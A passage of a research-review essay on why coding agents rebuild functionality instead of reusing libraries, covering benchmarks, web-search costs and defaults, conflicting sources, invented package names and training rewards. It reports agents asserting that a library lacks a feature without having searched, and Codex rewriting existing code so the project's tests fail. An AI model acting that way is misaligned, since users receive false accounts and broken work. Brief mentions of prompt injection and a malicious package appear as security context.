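The production library made the programs simpler but no more correct, since the one-point difference in tests passed is within the margin of error. It also made them about two and a half times as expensive to produce, because the agents spent tokens on reading and trying out the library. Luna used 4.26 million tokens per program with the production library and 1.46 million without one. Someone who looked only at test results and cost would conclude that the agents should have ignored the library.

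The test results were equal partly because of how the study was designed. Orlanski and colleagues chose only problems that an agent could solve without a library, since otherwise there would have been nothing to compare. The result doesn't extend to tasks such as encryption, where homemade code can pass its tests and still be unsafe.

The agents also got less out of the libraries than they could have. Their instructions told them to write a "thin adapter" around the library, read its documentation first and justify every line they wrote by hand. But their programs had a simplicity of 61.5, which means they were much longer or more complex than the experts' versions, which used the same library.

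When agents had written the library, the library itself was part of the problem. Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that failed at least one test and were longer than the reference. For 64% of these programs, they attribute the extra code mainly to a library that had roughly the right feature but was too rigid or too laborious to use. The library lacked the feature altogether in only 14%. The tuples in the seaborn case are a small example of the same problem.

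These percentages probably overstate the library's role in the failures. A single agent running on Luna classified each program once, and no human checked its labels. It classified each failure by the smallest change to the library that would have prevented it, which suits a study of library design but gives less attention to what the agent writing the program could have done better.

An agent can be right to avoid an existing library, though, because some libraries make a project worse. Programs written with DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries had an average simplicity score of 42.0, worse than the 46.3 for programs written without a library. In Haskell, about 70% of the agent-written libraries led to lower scores than using no library.

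### Searching for names already in memory

LibraryDesignBench scores depend on both the quality of a library and an agent's skill in using it. To isolate the skill, Orlanski and colleagues gave eight models the production libraries and a short prompt that asked them only to use the library and write little code. They call this version LibraryUseBench. Its score combines correctness and simplicity, with extra weight on correctness. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 66.9, and more capable models generally used the libraries better.

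This need not conflict with Amplifying's finding that newer Anthropic models write more custom code, because a model can become better at using libraries and also less inclined to choose one. Amplifying left the choice of tool to the model, while LibraryUseBench provides a library and an instruction to use it.

Orlanski and colleagues then tested Luna with four prompts, from the short one to the emphatic one that the agents in LibraryDesignBench received. They logged which parts of the library the agent saw, and compared these with the parts that the expert's reference program uses:

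| Prompt | Trials that never opened the library | Relevant parts never seen | Seen but not used | Used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 23.7% | 36% | 9% | 55% | 37.0 |
| Somewhat directive | 0.0% | 14% | 22% | 64% | 36.5 |
| More directive | 0.0% | 8% | 18% | 74% | 44.3 |
| Emphatic | 0.1% | 5% | 17% | 78% | 45.5 |

The only libraries that agents never opened were well-known ones, including Beautiful Soup, which reads web pages, in 85% of its trials and pandas in 76%. This is less serious than it sounds, because in 92% of these cases the agent still imported the library, relying on what the model remembered of it. But without looking at the library, the agent could not discover features that the model had forgotten or never learned.

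When agents did search, they mostly looked for names they already expected to find. Between 64% and 87% of their search terms looked like names from program code, such as `RevoluteJointBuilder`, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. A search like this can confirm that a remembered function exists, but it can't find a useful function whose name the agent doesn't know.

A search for the right name can also miss existing code. In one problem, Luna was using tantivy, a Rust library for searching text, and needed stemming, which lets a search for "running" also match "run". On its lowest reasoning setting, Luna searched the code for "Stemmer" but displayed only the first 100 lines of results. The relevant lines came later, so it concluded that tantivy had no built-in stemming. Luna's program scored 0. All six attempts on higher settings found the built-in stemmer and scored between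 79 and 96.

The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts, and in these experiments it mainly affected correctness. Luna passed 51.4% of tests at the lowest setting and 84.5% at the highest. The number of library files it read rose from 2 to about 15, and the cost per program rose from $0.023 to $0.149. Stronger prompts made the programs simpler but left correctness about the same.

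### Finding code and using it

Luna's results show that reducing one of the two failures may not fix the other. The somewhat directive prompt told the agent to read the documentation before writing any code. The share of trials in which it did so rose from 13% to 88%, and the share of relevant parts it never saw fell from 36% to 14%. But the agent left many of the newly seen parts unused, and the score didn't improve.

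More reading alone had not helped Luna, but its score rose when the next prompt described good use of the library. The prompt warned that importing a few constants or small helpers didn't count as using the library when the library could do the whole job. It also told the agent to reread its own code and delete anything the library already provided.

The emphatic prompt went further, but the agent only partly followed it. After its first successful run, the agent mentioned checking the code for things the library could do in 56% of trials, but it reopened the library in only 40%. With this prompt, Luna failed to see only 5% of the relevant parts, and it saw another 17% without using them.

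Faster or better search could help with the 5%, and with a much larger share when the prompt is short. It would not help with the 17%, and it would not have helped the RepoReuse agents reuse their own earlier functions, because they had nearly always opened those functions already. An agent that reads a function and then rewrites it may instead need clearer instructions, an example of how to call the function, or a function that is easier to use.

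Stronger models may have less trouble with this. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* ranks Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 highest for senior-level software engineering. None of them was among the four models in RepoReuse or the three that wrote programs for LibraryDesignBench. The comparison between a list and full source code used only Qwen3.7-plus, which had the lowest reuse of library functions in RepoReuse, and the comparison of prompts used Luna. Of the top three, only Opus 5.5 was tested on LibraryUseBench. It got the highest score even though it read only 1.4 library files per trial, compared with 4.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

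Unlike the agent fixing wiki typos, all these agents also worked on a machine where someone had already put the right code. In LibraryDesignBench the library was in a folder called `/library`, the prompt named it, and the agents had no internet access. An agent that relies on the web must first suspect that a suitable library exists. Even with the library in front of it, Luna often decided too early that a feature was missing. In a sample of 150 trials that Orlanski and colleagues labelled by hand, only 22% to 38% of Luna's first claims that the library lacked some feature came after a search for that feature.

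## What does a web search cost a coding agent?

Agents may skip searching for existing code because a search takes time, adds to the bill and fills part of the context window, while an agent that writes its own code can start at once. The search fee is about a cent, but reading the results can cost many times more. Default settings can also make it awkward to install whatever the agent finds.

### From the query to a working library

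If the agent fixing wiki typos had looked for an existing tool, it would have started with a query such as "edit MediaWiki pages from Python". *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025) shows that Claude Code's search tool returns only the titles and addresses of the top results. A title might mention Pywikibot, but the agent would have to open a page with a second tool to learn whether Pywikibot works on Fandom. Models that use OpenAI's search tool can also look for a word within an open page, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*.

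One search is rarely enough to choose a library. Anthropic's *Web search tool* estimates that a question about a single fact takes one to three searches and that a comparison can take ten or more. Choosing between Pywikibot and mwcleric is a comparison. Developers can cap searches per turn, and the cap of five in Anthropic's sample code would stop a ten-search comparison halfway.

Searches can also fail. If an agent sends too many requests, Anthropic's web search tool returns an error inside a response that is otherwise marked as successful. A search that runs but finds no matches returns an empty list. An agent that mistakes the error for an empty list could conclude that no library exists, even though the search never ran. Some websites can block automated access as well.

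The agent then has to install the library and try it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives a command two minutes by default and then usually moves it to the background, so a slow installation continues but the agent has to check on it later. The new library may also conflict with others in the project. Twist and Zhang suspect that this kind of trouble makes agents reluctant to add dependencies.

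The delay depends mostly on how much the agent reads. Anthropic mentions only a pause while a search runs. OpenAI warns that a question needing several sources might take several minutes, and its sample code for a long research run allows 15 minutes. But that run is for a report on the economics of a drug, and checking whether a wiki library exists should be much quicker.

### Fees and tokens

All three large American providers charge developers by the search:

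| Provider | Price per 1,000 searches | Free searches |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $10 | None listed |
| OpenAI | $10 | None listed |
| Google (Gemini 3 models) | $14 | 5,000 a month |

Anthropic's price has not changed since the tool launched in May 2025. Willison's (2025) *Introducing web search on the Anthropic API* described it then as slightly more than the $3 to $9 that the search company Brave charged for direct access to its results. Google charged $35 at launch, according to The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing*, and has since cut its price by 60%.

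Anthropic and OpenAI also charge for the text that a search brings in. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a model uses 6,039 input tokens to look up a mathematician's date of birth with one search. The same number appears as the output count in another of the guide's examples, so it is probably a placeholder, not a measurement.

Full pages can be much longer. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Heads up*, a developer who had built a website-reading tool described pages of 40,000 tokens. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2. Reading one such page would cost 32 cents with Astra, 32 times the search fee, or 8 cents with Sol. OpenAI limits web search to 128,000 tokens even if the model's own context window is larger, and three such pages would nearly reach that limit.

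A web page adds to the cost of every step after the agent reads it, because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model each time. OpenAI heavily discounts text it has recently processed, to 40 cents per million tokens for Astra. At that rate, a 40,000-token page adds 1.6 cents to each later step, or 80 cents over 50 steps.

Harnesses can reduce how much of an agent's context window a web search uses. Claude Code can start a subagent, a separate model session with its own context window, and the main conversation receives only the subagent's final answer. A subagent could read five manuals and return one paragraph. Anthropic's newer search tools also let Claude write code that filters the results before they reach the context window.

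The number of searches is hard to predict. Google charges for each search, and one prompt to Gemini can trigger several. In *Gemini 3.x Search Grounding*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that fewer than 500 prompts had produced more than 5,000 searches. At more than ten searches per prompt, each prompt cost at least 14 cents once the free searches ran out. This is only one user's bill, and the thread doesn't show what the user asked for.

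These prices apply to developers who pay by use. People with a monthly subscription are more likely to notice that a search makes them wait longer or uses up some of their allowance.

### What the default settings allow

Both Codex and Claude Code can search the web, but Codex puts more obstacles between finding a library and installing it.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Web search on the user's machine | On, from OpenAI's stored index | Available, subject to permission rules |
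| Internet access for commands | Off unless the user approves it | No sandbox by default, but permission rules apply |

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and websites an agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands inside a sandbox with the internet switched off. Codex can still find Pywikibot through its search tool, but it must ask the user before running `pip install pywikibot`. A user who has left the agent to work alone may not answer for an hour. OpenAI also offers an automatic reviewer that can approve such requests, but its extra model calls add to usage.

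The cloud version of Codex is stricter. It installs the project's specified libraries during a setup phase with internet access, and then the agent works offline by default. If the agent needs another library partway through, it can add the name to the manifest but can't download the library to test it. It's easier for the agent to finish with working code by writing the function itself. This may have contributed to the low rate of new dependencies that Twist and Zhang found, since Codex was one of the five agents they studied, but they did not compare agents with and without internet access.

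OpenAI's *Config basics* gives security as the reason for the stored index. A live web page can contain hidden instructions that an agent might follow (prompt injection), and showing the agent stored results lowers that risk. But stored results can be incomplete or out of date. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns of both problems with a similar restriction in a different product, and it guarantees no refresh time. An old copy would be good enough for a long-established library like Pywikibot, but less useful for a library released last week or one whose latest version works differently.

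Users can switch Codex to live search, and it switches automatically when given full access to the machine. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer option that provides fresh search results but lets the agent open only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. Vaughan recommends that teams combine it with a list of permitted sites that covers documentation for the libraries they already use. This is sensible for security, but such a list will keep the agent from learning about other libraries.

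According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and its search and page-reading tools run outside the sandbox even when it is on. Commands inside the sandbox need approval the first time they contact a new site. So if the developer with the wiki typos was using Claude Code's standard settings, Claude would have needed at most the developer's permission to search the web.

### When a search pays for itself

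A search is worth making when p × S > c, where p is the chance of finding a usable library, S is the saving from using it, and c is the cost of searching. The break-even chance is c divided by S.

Both p and S are easy to overstate. A library saves nothing if the agent finds it but writes its own version anyway, so p should cover only libraries that the agent would go on to use. It should also exclude libraries that the agent would have used from memory without searching. S should be the saving left after subtracting the work of adopting the library.

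This example uses OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, including $40 per million output tokens, but the other numbers are illustrative. The agent makes three searches for 3 cents and reads 25,000 tokens for 20 cents, so c is 23 cents. Without a library, it writes 3,000 lines at ten tokens per line, which costs $1.20. With one, it writes 200 lines for 8 cents. S is therefore $1.12, and the search pays for itself if the chance of success is above 21%.

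| Task and savings counted | S | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 lines, this session only | $1.12 | 21% |
| 3,000 lines, plus two hours of later maintenance at $50 an hour | $101.12 | 0.2% |
| 20 lines, this session only | Less than $0.01 | Never pays |

For editing wikis, 21% is a low threshold because so many people have needed to do it. Writing the 20-line function costs 0.8 cents, which is less than the one-cent search fee alone. An agent that searched before writing every small function would waste money, so skipping a search is often correct.

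The agent can also spend the 23 cents in stages. Suppose the first search costs 5 cents, including 5,000 tokens of results, and shows whether a promising library exists. The agent spends the other 18 cents only if one does. The first search is worth making when p × ($1.12 − $0.18) is more than 5 cents, which lowers the break-even chance to about 5%.

If the pages stayed in the conversation for 50 more steps, their 25,000 tokens would add 50 cents to c at the discounted rate. But the 2,800 extra lines of custom code would stay too, adding 56 cents to S. Together, these changes would raise the break-even chance for the full search from 21% to 43%, which is still low for a common problem. Waiting may matter more than these token costs, since a minute of a person's time costs 83 cents at $50 an hour, but writing 3,000 lines keeps people waiting as well.

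As models get cheaper, searching becomes more expensive relative to writing code, because the search fee stays the same. At ten tokens per line, the one-cent fee would pay for 25 lines from Astra or 100 from Sol. Google's fee of 1.4 cents would pay for about 370 lines from Gemini 3.8 Flash at its 2026 price. An agent that minimized only its own bill would search less as writing became cheaper, even though people would still have to maintain the code.

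The second row of the table has by far the largest saving, and almost all of it goes to whoever maintains the code later. The user pays for the search now and has to wait for it. LibraryDesignBench showed a version of this trade-off. Programs that used an established library cost more to produce but were simpler, and that simplicity helps only people who read or change them afterwards.

### Do agents look when looking is cheap?

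If cost were the main reason agents skip research, they should search wherever searching is cheap. Searching a local folder is one of the cheapest searches an agent can do. On Mac and Linux, Claude Code uses the standard `find` and `grep` commands for this, so there is no search fee and the only charge is for tokens. It also runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking permission.

The evidence from local folders is mixed. At the start of each RepoReuse chain, agents opened most of the relevant library functions, so they do look through a project when instructed to reuse its code. But Luna sometimes didn't open a library until it got a stronger prompt to read the documentation first. Reading took the same effort under both prompts, so effort alone can't explain the difference.

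The cost explanation is a reasonable reading of Luna's trials. Luna skipped only famous libraries, so looking at them had little expected benefit, and even a small cost could have outweighed it. The explanation fits the wiki case less well, because Claude wrote thousands of lines and existing code could have saved much of that work.

Anthropic's search fee stayed the same while the share of custom code in Amplifying's tests nearly doubled. Something else must have changed, which is further evidence against the fee as the main cause.

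A package registry would make a better test than a local folder, because the agent wouldn't know in advance that a suitable library was there. The command `npm search`, for example, lists JavaScript libraries that match a few words. Researchers could give agents free, instant access to this command, with permission already granted, and count how often they used it before writing something a library already does. Making search faster, cheaper and easier to get permission for would be a good remedy if agents used the command often, but would not help much if they rarely did.

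It is also unclear how the price or delay of a search would influence a model. In the basic loop, the model does not pay for the search or experience the wait. Price and delay can affect its behaviour only indirectly, for example through an instruction to be quick, a cap on searches, or training that favours short sessions or takes place offline.

### How models decide whether to search

According to Anthropic's guide for developers, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and product information that might have changed. Claude answers directly when it can rely on stable knowledge, such as "coding concepts".

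These criteria would explain why Lynch saw Claude search for its own features but not while coding. They concern whether the model can answer without help, not whether somebody else's code would be better than its own. A capable model can nearly always write something that works, so coding tasks may almost never seem to require a search.

An independent test of OpenAI's search tool found a similar pattern. In *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, rhyannonjoy reports that the model never searched when asked for static facts or trivial arithmetic. According to rhyannonjoy's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, it searched in every recorded run for an open-ended research question and for an ambiguous one. OpenAI charges the same fee for every search, so the type of question seems to have made the difference. The test covered only a handful of runs, and the results may not carry over to programming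 tasks.

Developers can override the model's choice. Anthropic says that instructions can make Claude search more or less readily, and OpenAI has a setting that forces a search. Forcing one before every piece of code would catch cases like the wiki bot, but the agent would also have to search before writing every 20-line function. With a more selective instruction, the model would still have to decide which tasks are worth a search.

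Models don't always judge this well. Luna usually claimed that a library lacked a feature without searching for it. The Gemini user's model may have made the opposite error, if those prompts didn't need ten searches each. For prior-art research, the model also has to estimate p without knowing which libraries exist, and it is most likely to underestimate p when the library is obscure and a search would help find it. It can still base its estimate on the task. For example, thousands of fan wikis run on the same software, so someone has probably written a program to edit them.

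An agent can also decide to search partway through a job. A request to fix typos may look like a 20-line job at first, so skipping the search is reasonable. After several hundred lines, the agent has good evidence that the job is bigger, and a search costing a few cents could still save it from writing most of the rest. The basic loop doesn't prompt the agent to reconsider, and Claude went on to write about 3,000 lines.

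## What happens when the sources an agent finds disagree?

A search may return pages that give different instructions for the same job, mostly because libraries change while old pages stay online. Many libraries publish separate documentation for each version, and a search engine may rank an old version's page first because more sites link to it. An old forum answer keeps its votes even after the library removes the function it recommends. An abandoned package can also rank high because years of tutorials link to it.

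Sources can disagree even when they are all up to date. One experienced programmer may recommend a fast library and another a small one, and companies publish comparisons in which their own product wins. An agent can settle a disagreement about versions by running a command, but no short test will show which of two working libraries suits a project better.

### A conflict that two commands can settle

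Suppose a project uses Pydantic, a Python library that checks the format of data, and an agent has to convert a Pydantic object into an ordinary dictionary. It finds three sources:

- The registry page offers version 2 of Pydantic, in which the method for this is `model_dump()`.
- The project's README calls for a version below 2, where `model_dump()` does not exist.
- A forum answer from 2020 recommends `dict()`, the method in version 1.

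The agent can first run `pip show pydantic`, which prints the installed version. If that is 1.10, the forum answer is right and the registry page is wrong for this project. If it is version 2, the README is probably out of date and the agent should use `model_dump()`.

The agent can then call the method on a small test object. It has to read the output carefully, because version 2 still accepts `dict()` but prints a warning that the method is deprecated, meaning the maintainers advise against it and may remove it. An agent that checked only whether the test ran could choose a method that a later version lacks. Both commands take seconds and incur no search fee.

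### Outdated code and outdated memory

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested how models respond to outdated code. They found 17 functions whose inputs had changed, drawn from five Python projects, and asked two models to write code that called them. They gave the models the old version of the function, the current version, both or neither, without saying which was current.

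Given only the old version of the code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote an outdated call in 15 of the 17 cases and gpt-4.1-mini in 13. Given neither version, the models wrote no outdated calls but got only one of the 17 right. Adding the current version prevented most of the outdated calls, and the order of the two versions made no overall difference. The prompts told the models to use the supplied code, and both models are weak by current standards, so agents today may well do better.

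A model's memory can also be the outdated source. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to functions in eight Python libraries, all made after the models' training cutoffs. For each change, the models had to write an example that used the changed function.

| The model received | Examples that used the change | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|
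| A short description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| The description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Full documentation roughly doubled the share of all examples that both used the change and ran, from about 32% to 62%. Functions that had changed only slightly, such as by gaining or losing an input, were the hardest. With documentation, 58% of attempts at these ran, compared with 77% for deprecated functions, where the model mainly had to switch to an existing alternative. Models may be more likely to miss a change when it differs only slightly from what they learned in training.

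These models are old, with training data that ends in 2023, and they could not run their code. A coding agent would see the error and could try again. Running the code would help less with a deprecated function that still works. Ashik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. Telling a model that a function is deprecated may not be enough. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told three small Llama 3 models that functions in their own answers were deprecated, and the models mostly kept using them.

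Models can also combine two sources into code that fits neither. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) changed some of the names in a real library and gave models the new ones. Models mixed old and new versions of a name in 8% of cases with five changed names and 35% with ten.

### When the first result is wrong

An agent doing its own search also decides when to stop reading. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten models questions about fictional people and places, so the models could not answer from memory. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. The agent could make up to three tool calls, and each search or opened document counted as one.

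Putting the wrong document above the right one made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth, Fable 5, was unclear because some responses were missing. When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models all the evidence in full, they found an order effect in only one model.

One explanation for wrong answers is that agents stop before they reach the right document. This fits Opus 5, which never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where the wrong document came first and it also opened the right one. But GPT-5.6 Sol still gave the wrong answer in 69% of such trials. Some models often declined to answer, which is sensible when the evidence is contradictory, but an agent that has to deliver a program can rarely do that.

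The order of results seems to matter less in longer research. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that agents adopted false conclusions 66.2% of the time when the misleading pages were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were spread throughout and 64.5% when they were at the back. Those rates are high, and *DRNOISE* (2026) found that adding one plausible document with a conflicting answer cut four models' accuracy by 66 to 88 points. None of these three studies used programming tasks, where an agent can often run a test instead of choosing which page to believe.

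### Instructions usually beat code

A context file can also go out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for messages while the code used Python's logging library. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

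The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the way the harness presents the two sources. The context file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. AI companies train models to give tool output less authority, as a defence against prompt injection. When the researchers then added a sentence to the user's own instructions saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, 91.4% of choices followed the code.

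Web pages also arrive as tool output, so a context file that names an abandoned library would probably outweigh a registry page recommending its successor, although Xu and Wu did not test this. A wrong file can even be worse than no file. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents followed good conventions in 33% of decisions when they had to infer them from the code alone, but in none when a written standard demanded worse ones.

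### Searching during real programming work

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 tasks from real Python projects, with and without web search. The tasks fell into four groups, giving 32 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and group. Search improved the score in 20 of them and lowered it in ten.

In one task that an agent failed despite searching, the project used an old version of Django, a library for building websites. Although the version number was available on the machine, the agent assumed a newer version, searched for information about that version, and made a change that broke the project's tests.

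In another case, the agent searched for how a code-checking tool called repo-review groups its checks into "families". The first result was relevant, but others concerned architecture software, legal software and a state employment programme. The agent fell back on a common Python pattern for registering plugins, and its code registered the plugin twice and failed the tests.

These cases don't show how often each problem occurs, but they suggest that agents need to check results against the project before using them. Encouraging agents to search can still help. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 56.7 with a prompt that encouraged searching, compared with 48.5 with its usual prompt, and ran about 2.8 times as many searches.

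### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes name packages from memory that are not in any registry. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave each of five models about 40,000 programming prompts and checked every package they mentioned against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions referred to packages that did not exist when the model named them. A 2024 study with the same prompts found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

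The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so asking a second model is a poor check. Looking the name up in the registry is better, and Churilov notes that agents that can look things up might avoid the problem entirely. But a package that exists may still be the wrong one. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and at least one of those packages was malicious.

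Some names that look invented are real. Python programmers install the image library OpenCV with `pip install opencv-python` but load it with `import cv2`. Raj and Sahu (2026) use this example in *Names Can Hurt* to explain why a checker must match the two names. When Churilov corrected an earlier list of names that all five models had supposedly invented, 26 turned out to be correct import names of real packages.

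### Choosing packages and versions

Twist and Zhang found that agents stated a version for 75% of the dependencies they added, whereas earlier research on chat models found versions in only about 9% of discussions of libraries. Stating a version helps others reproduce the project, but the version may be old.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known security flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A corrected version was available in 87% of the agents' cases. In 37% of them, moving to it required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code, compared with 13% for people. Agents may have been recalling old version numbers, but the differences could also arise because agents and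 people were working on different kinds of projects.

The same data cast some doubt on Twist and Zhang's finding that agents add libraries in only 1.3% of pull requests. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions by agents, while Twist and Zhang found 2,128 in a large part of the same collection of pull requests. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, and a few large pull requests could account for many of the additions they counted, but the 1.3% figure may also be too low.

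Neither count measures whether a library was the right choice. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark for this, DepDec-Bench, but have not yet run models on it. In one group of tasks, the project already has a suitable dependency, and an agent fails if it adds another or writes its own version. In another group, adding a library is justified. A third group penalises unnecessary additions, so an agent can't score well by always importing a library.

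*YUL* (2026) describes a test focused on outdated versions, with 60 tasks across six package systems. The prompts ask for a feature without mentioning dependencies, so the agent can use a library or write its own code. All the tasks are based on very popular packages, so they are a weak test of whether agents can find obscure ones.

### Does disagreement lead to custom code?

Contradictory sources might lead agents to write their own code instead of reusing existing code. An agent with three incompatible sets of instructions may be unable to tell which is reliable, but it can write its own function and test it immediately. Reading more pages also makes a search take more work and may lower the chance that the agent uses a library.

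No published study appears to have tested this idea. Researchers could test it by giving agents the same task with either consistent or contradictory pages about a suitable library, then counting how often the agents wrote their own version. Most of the experiments above specify the function or ask a factual question, so the agents don't have to choose between using a library and writing their own code.

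The idea is weaker when the agent can install the library, because it can then test a library call as quickly as its own function. Disagreement should therefore matter most when the agent is offline, or when the sources recommend different libraries and a quick test can't decide between them.

The repo-review case comes close to the proposed pattern, since the agent fell back on something familiar after a confusing search. But most of the search results were irrelevant rather than contradictory. The agent also wrote code that failed, and being able to test that code did not make the task succeed.

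The evidence suggests that models often follow one source, or their own memory, without resolving the disagreement. They will probably then make an outdated call or use the wrong version of a library, which is a different error from rebuilding the library. But an outdated call can lead to rebuilding if it fails and the agent replaces it with its own code.

Session records could help distinguish these explanations. An agent put off by contradictory sources would have opened at least two of them before it started building, while an agent working from memory might have opened none. In the wiki case, Claude reportedly ran no web search for existing tools, so contradictory search results can't explain why it wrote 3,000 lines.

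## What do coding tests and training reward?

Training may teach models to write code without first looking for existing code. If training rewards working code but not finding a library, it gives a model little incentive to learn to search, even when a search would take little effort and the results would agree. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from public benchmarks and academic projects, not from inside AI companies.

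### How a model learns from tests

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score. Each coding task comes with an environment, usually a container, which is a package of files and software that works like a separate computer. The model works there as a coding agent, reading files and running commands, until it submits its code. A program then runs automated tests on the code and turns the results into a score. The score may be the share of tests passed, or 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise.

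In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely and the choices in worse ones less likely.

People who build these environments often cut off the internet, at least while the tests run. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns developers' recorded sessions with coding agents into test tasks. It uses an agent with internet access to prepare each container, and that agent must install everything the project's tests need because the tests later run offline. Code that imports a library that isn't installed would normally fail, even if that library were the best choice.

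A sealed environment could discourage a model from using libraries, as an invented example shows. The model makes eight attempts at a task in a container without internet access. In five, it writes its own code and passes. In the other three, it first tries to install a library and can't. Two of those attempts still pass, but the third runs out of time and scores 0 instead of 1. The average score is 0.875, so each passing attempt is 0.125 above average and the failed one is 0.875 below. On average, the three attempts that tried to install a library are 0.21 below, so training would make the model less likely to try, even though the installs failed only because the container was offline.

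A model might learn this only for offline work and still install libraries when it has a connection. It could also learn to use whatever is already on the machine. That would fit the pull requests Twist and Zhang studied, in which agents imported external libraries far more often than they added new ones, though ordinary maintenance work would produce the same pattern.

### Why tests can't tell a library call from a copy

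Suppose a test gives a function the wiki text `'''Hyrule''' is a kingdom` and expects `Hyrule is a kingdom` in return. A short call to mwparserfromhell passes, and so does the 122-line routine that Claude wrote for the wiki typos. Adding a thousand similar tests would not distinguish the two solutions as long as both return the right text.

Test designers have a good reason to check only results, because a test that required one library would fail a program that used an equally good one. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, tests only behaviour so that agents can choose any algorithm, structure or programming language.

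If a score treats custom code and library use alike and every attempt passes, training doesn't favour either approach, and the model keeps whatever habit it had before. Custom code gains an advantage only when something lowers the scores of attempts that use a library, such as a blocked installation, a mistake in calling an unfamiliar function or a penalty for the tokens used to read documentation.

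Tests of behaviour also don't measure how a program is organised, so an agent loses no points for putting everything into one long file. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median solution had three files, compared with 15 in the original program. The solutions were also shorter, with a median of 1,173 lines against 3,068, though missing features may explain some of that difference.

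Some reinforcement learning doesn't rely on tests. *Building to the Test*, by Yanuo Ma and colleagues, cites a method that scores code by its similarity to a human programmer's fix, for cases where running tests on a large scale is impractical. Such a score would favour whichever the human had used, a library call or custom code.

### When cost enters the score

Suppose training also penalizes cost, so that reward = pass rate − λ × cost. Here λ (lambda) sets how much each dollar spent lowers the reward. At λ = 0.1, a dollar lowers it as much as a 10-percentage-point drop in pass rate would, and at λ = 0, cost has no effect.

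The LibraryDesignBench comparison of programs written with and without an established library provides numbers for the formula:

- Without a library, reward = 0.864 − 0.098λ.
- With the established library, reward = 0.854 − 0.240λ.

The first minus the second is 0.010 + 0.142λ, which is positive for every λ of zero or more. On these averages, writing everything by hand always earns more. The gap widens as the charge for cost rises:

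| Points deducted per dollar | No library | Established library | Library by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| 10 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 81.5 | 73.4 | 77.9 |
| 100 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 69.2 |

The first row is weak evidence. Orlanski and colleagues report a standard error of 1.0 point for each of the first two pass rates, so the one-point difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4. The library could easily be as good as no library, or slightly better. The 14-cent difference in cost is much more certain, with a standard error of 2 cents. Even if the library were really 1.8 points better, which is near the top of the plausible range, deducting about 13 points per dollar of cost would cancel its lead.

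The averages also hide a difference between models. GLM 5.3 Flash passed 85.6% of tests with the established library and 83.7% without one, so a score based only on tests would favour the library. But it used 9.83 million tokens per program with the library and 3.28 million without. Deducting 0.3 points per million tokens would be enough to reverse the order. The other two models passed more tests without the library, although these differences are also small compared with their margins of error.

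The formula applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, all of which an agent could finish without a library. For a much larger program, writing everything from scratch would eventually take more work than reading the library's documentation. A different score could also reverse the result. On Orlanski and colleagues' own score, which includes simplicity as well as correctness, the established library is well ahead.

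Orlanski and colleagues tested finished models and didn't train any. Their results show which choice this reward would favour, but not whether any company uses such a reward or whether a model trained on it would stop using libraries.

Training can also penalize effort indirectly, through limits on time or steps, but only if attempts reach those limits. ProgramBench allows 1,000 steps and six hours per task, and in 98.1% of runs, agents submitted their work before reaching either limit. Training with limits this generous would put little pressure on a model to save effort.

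### Benchmarks that require rebuilding

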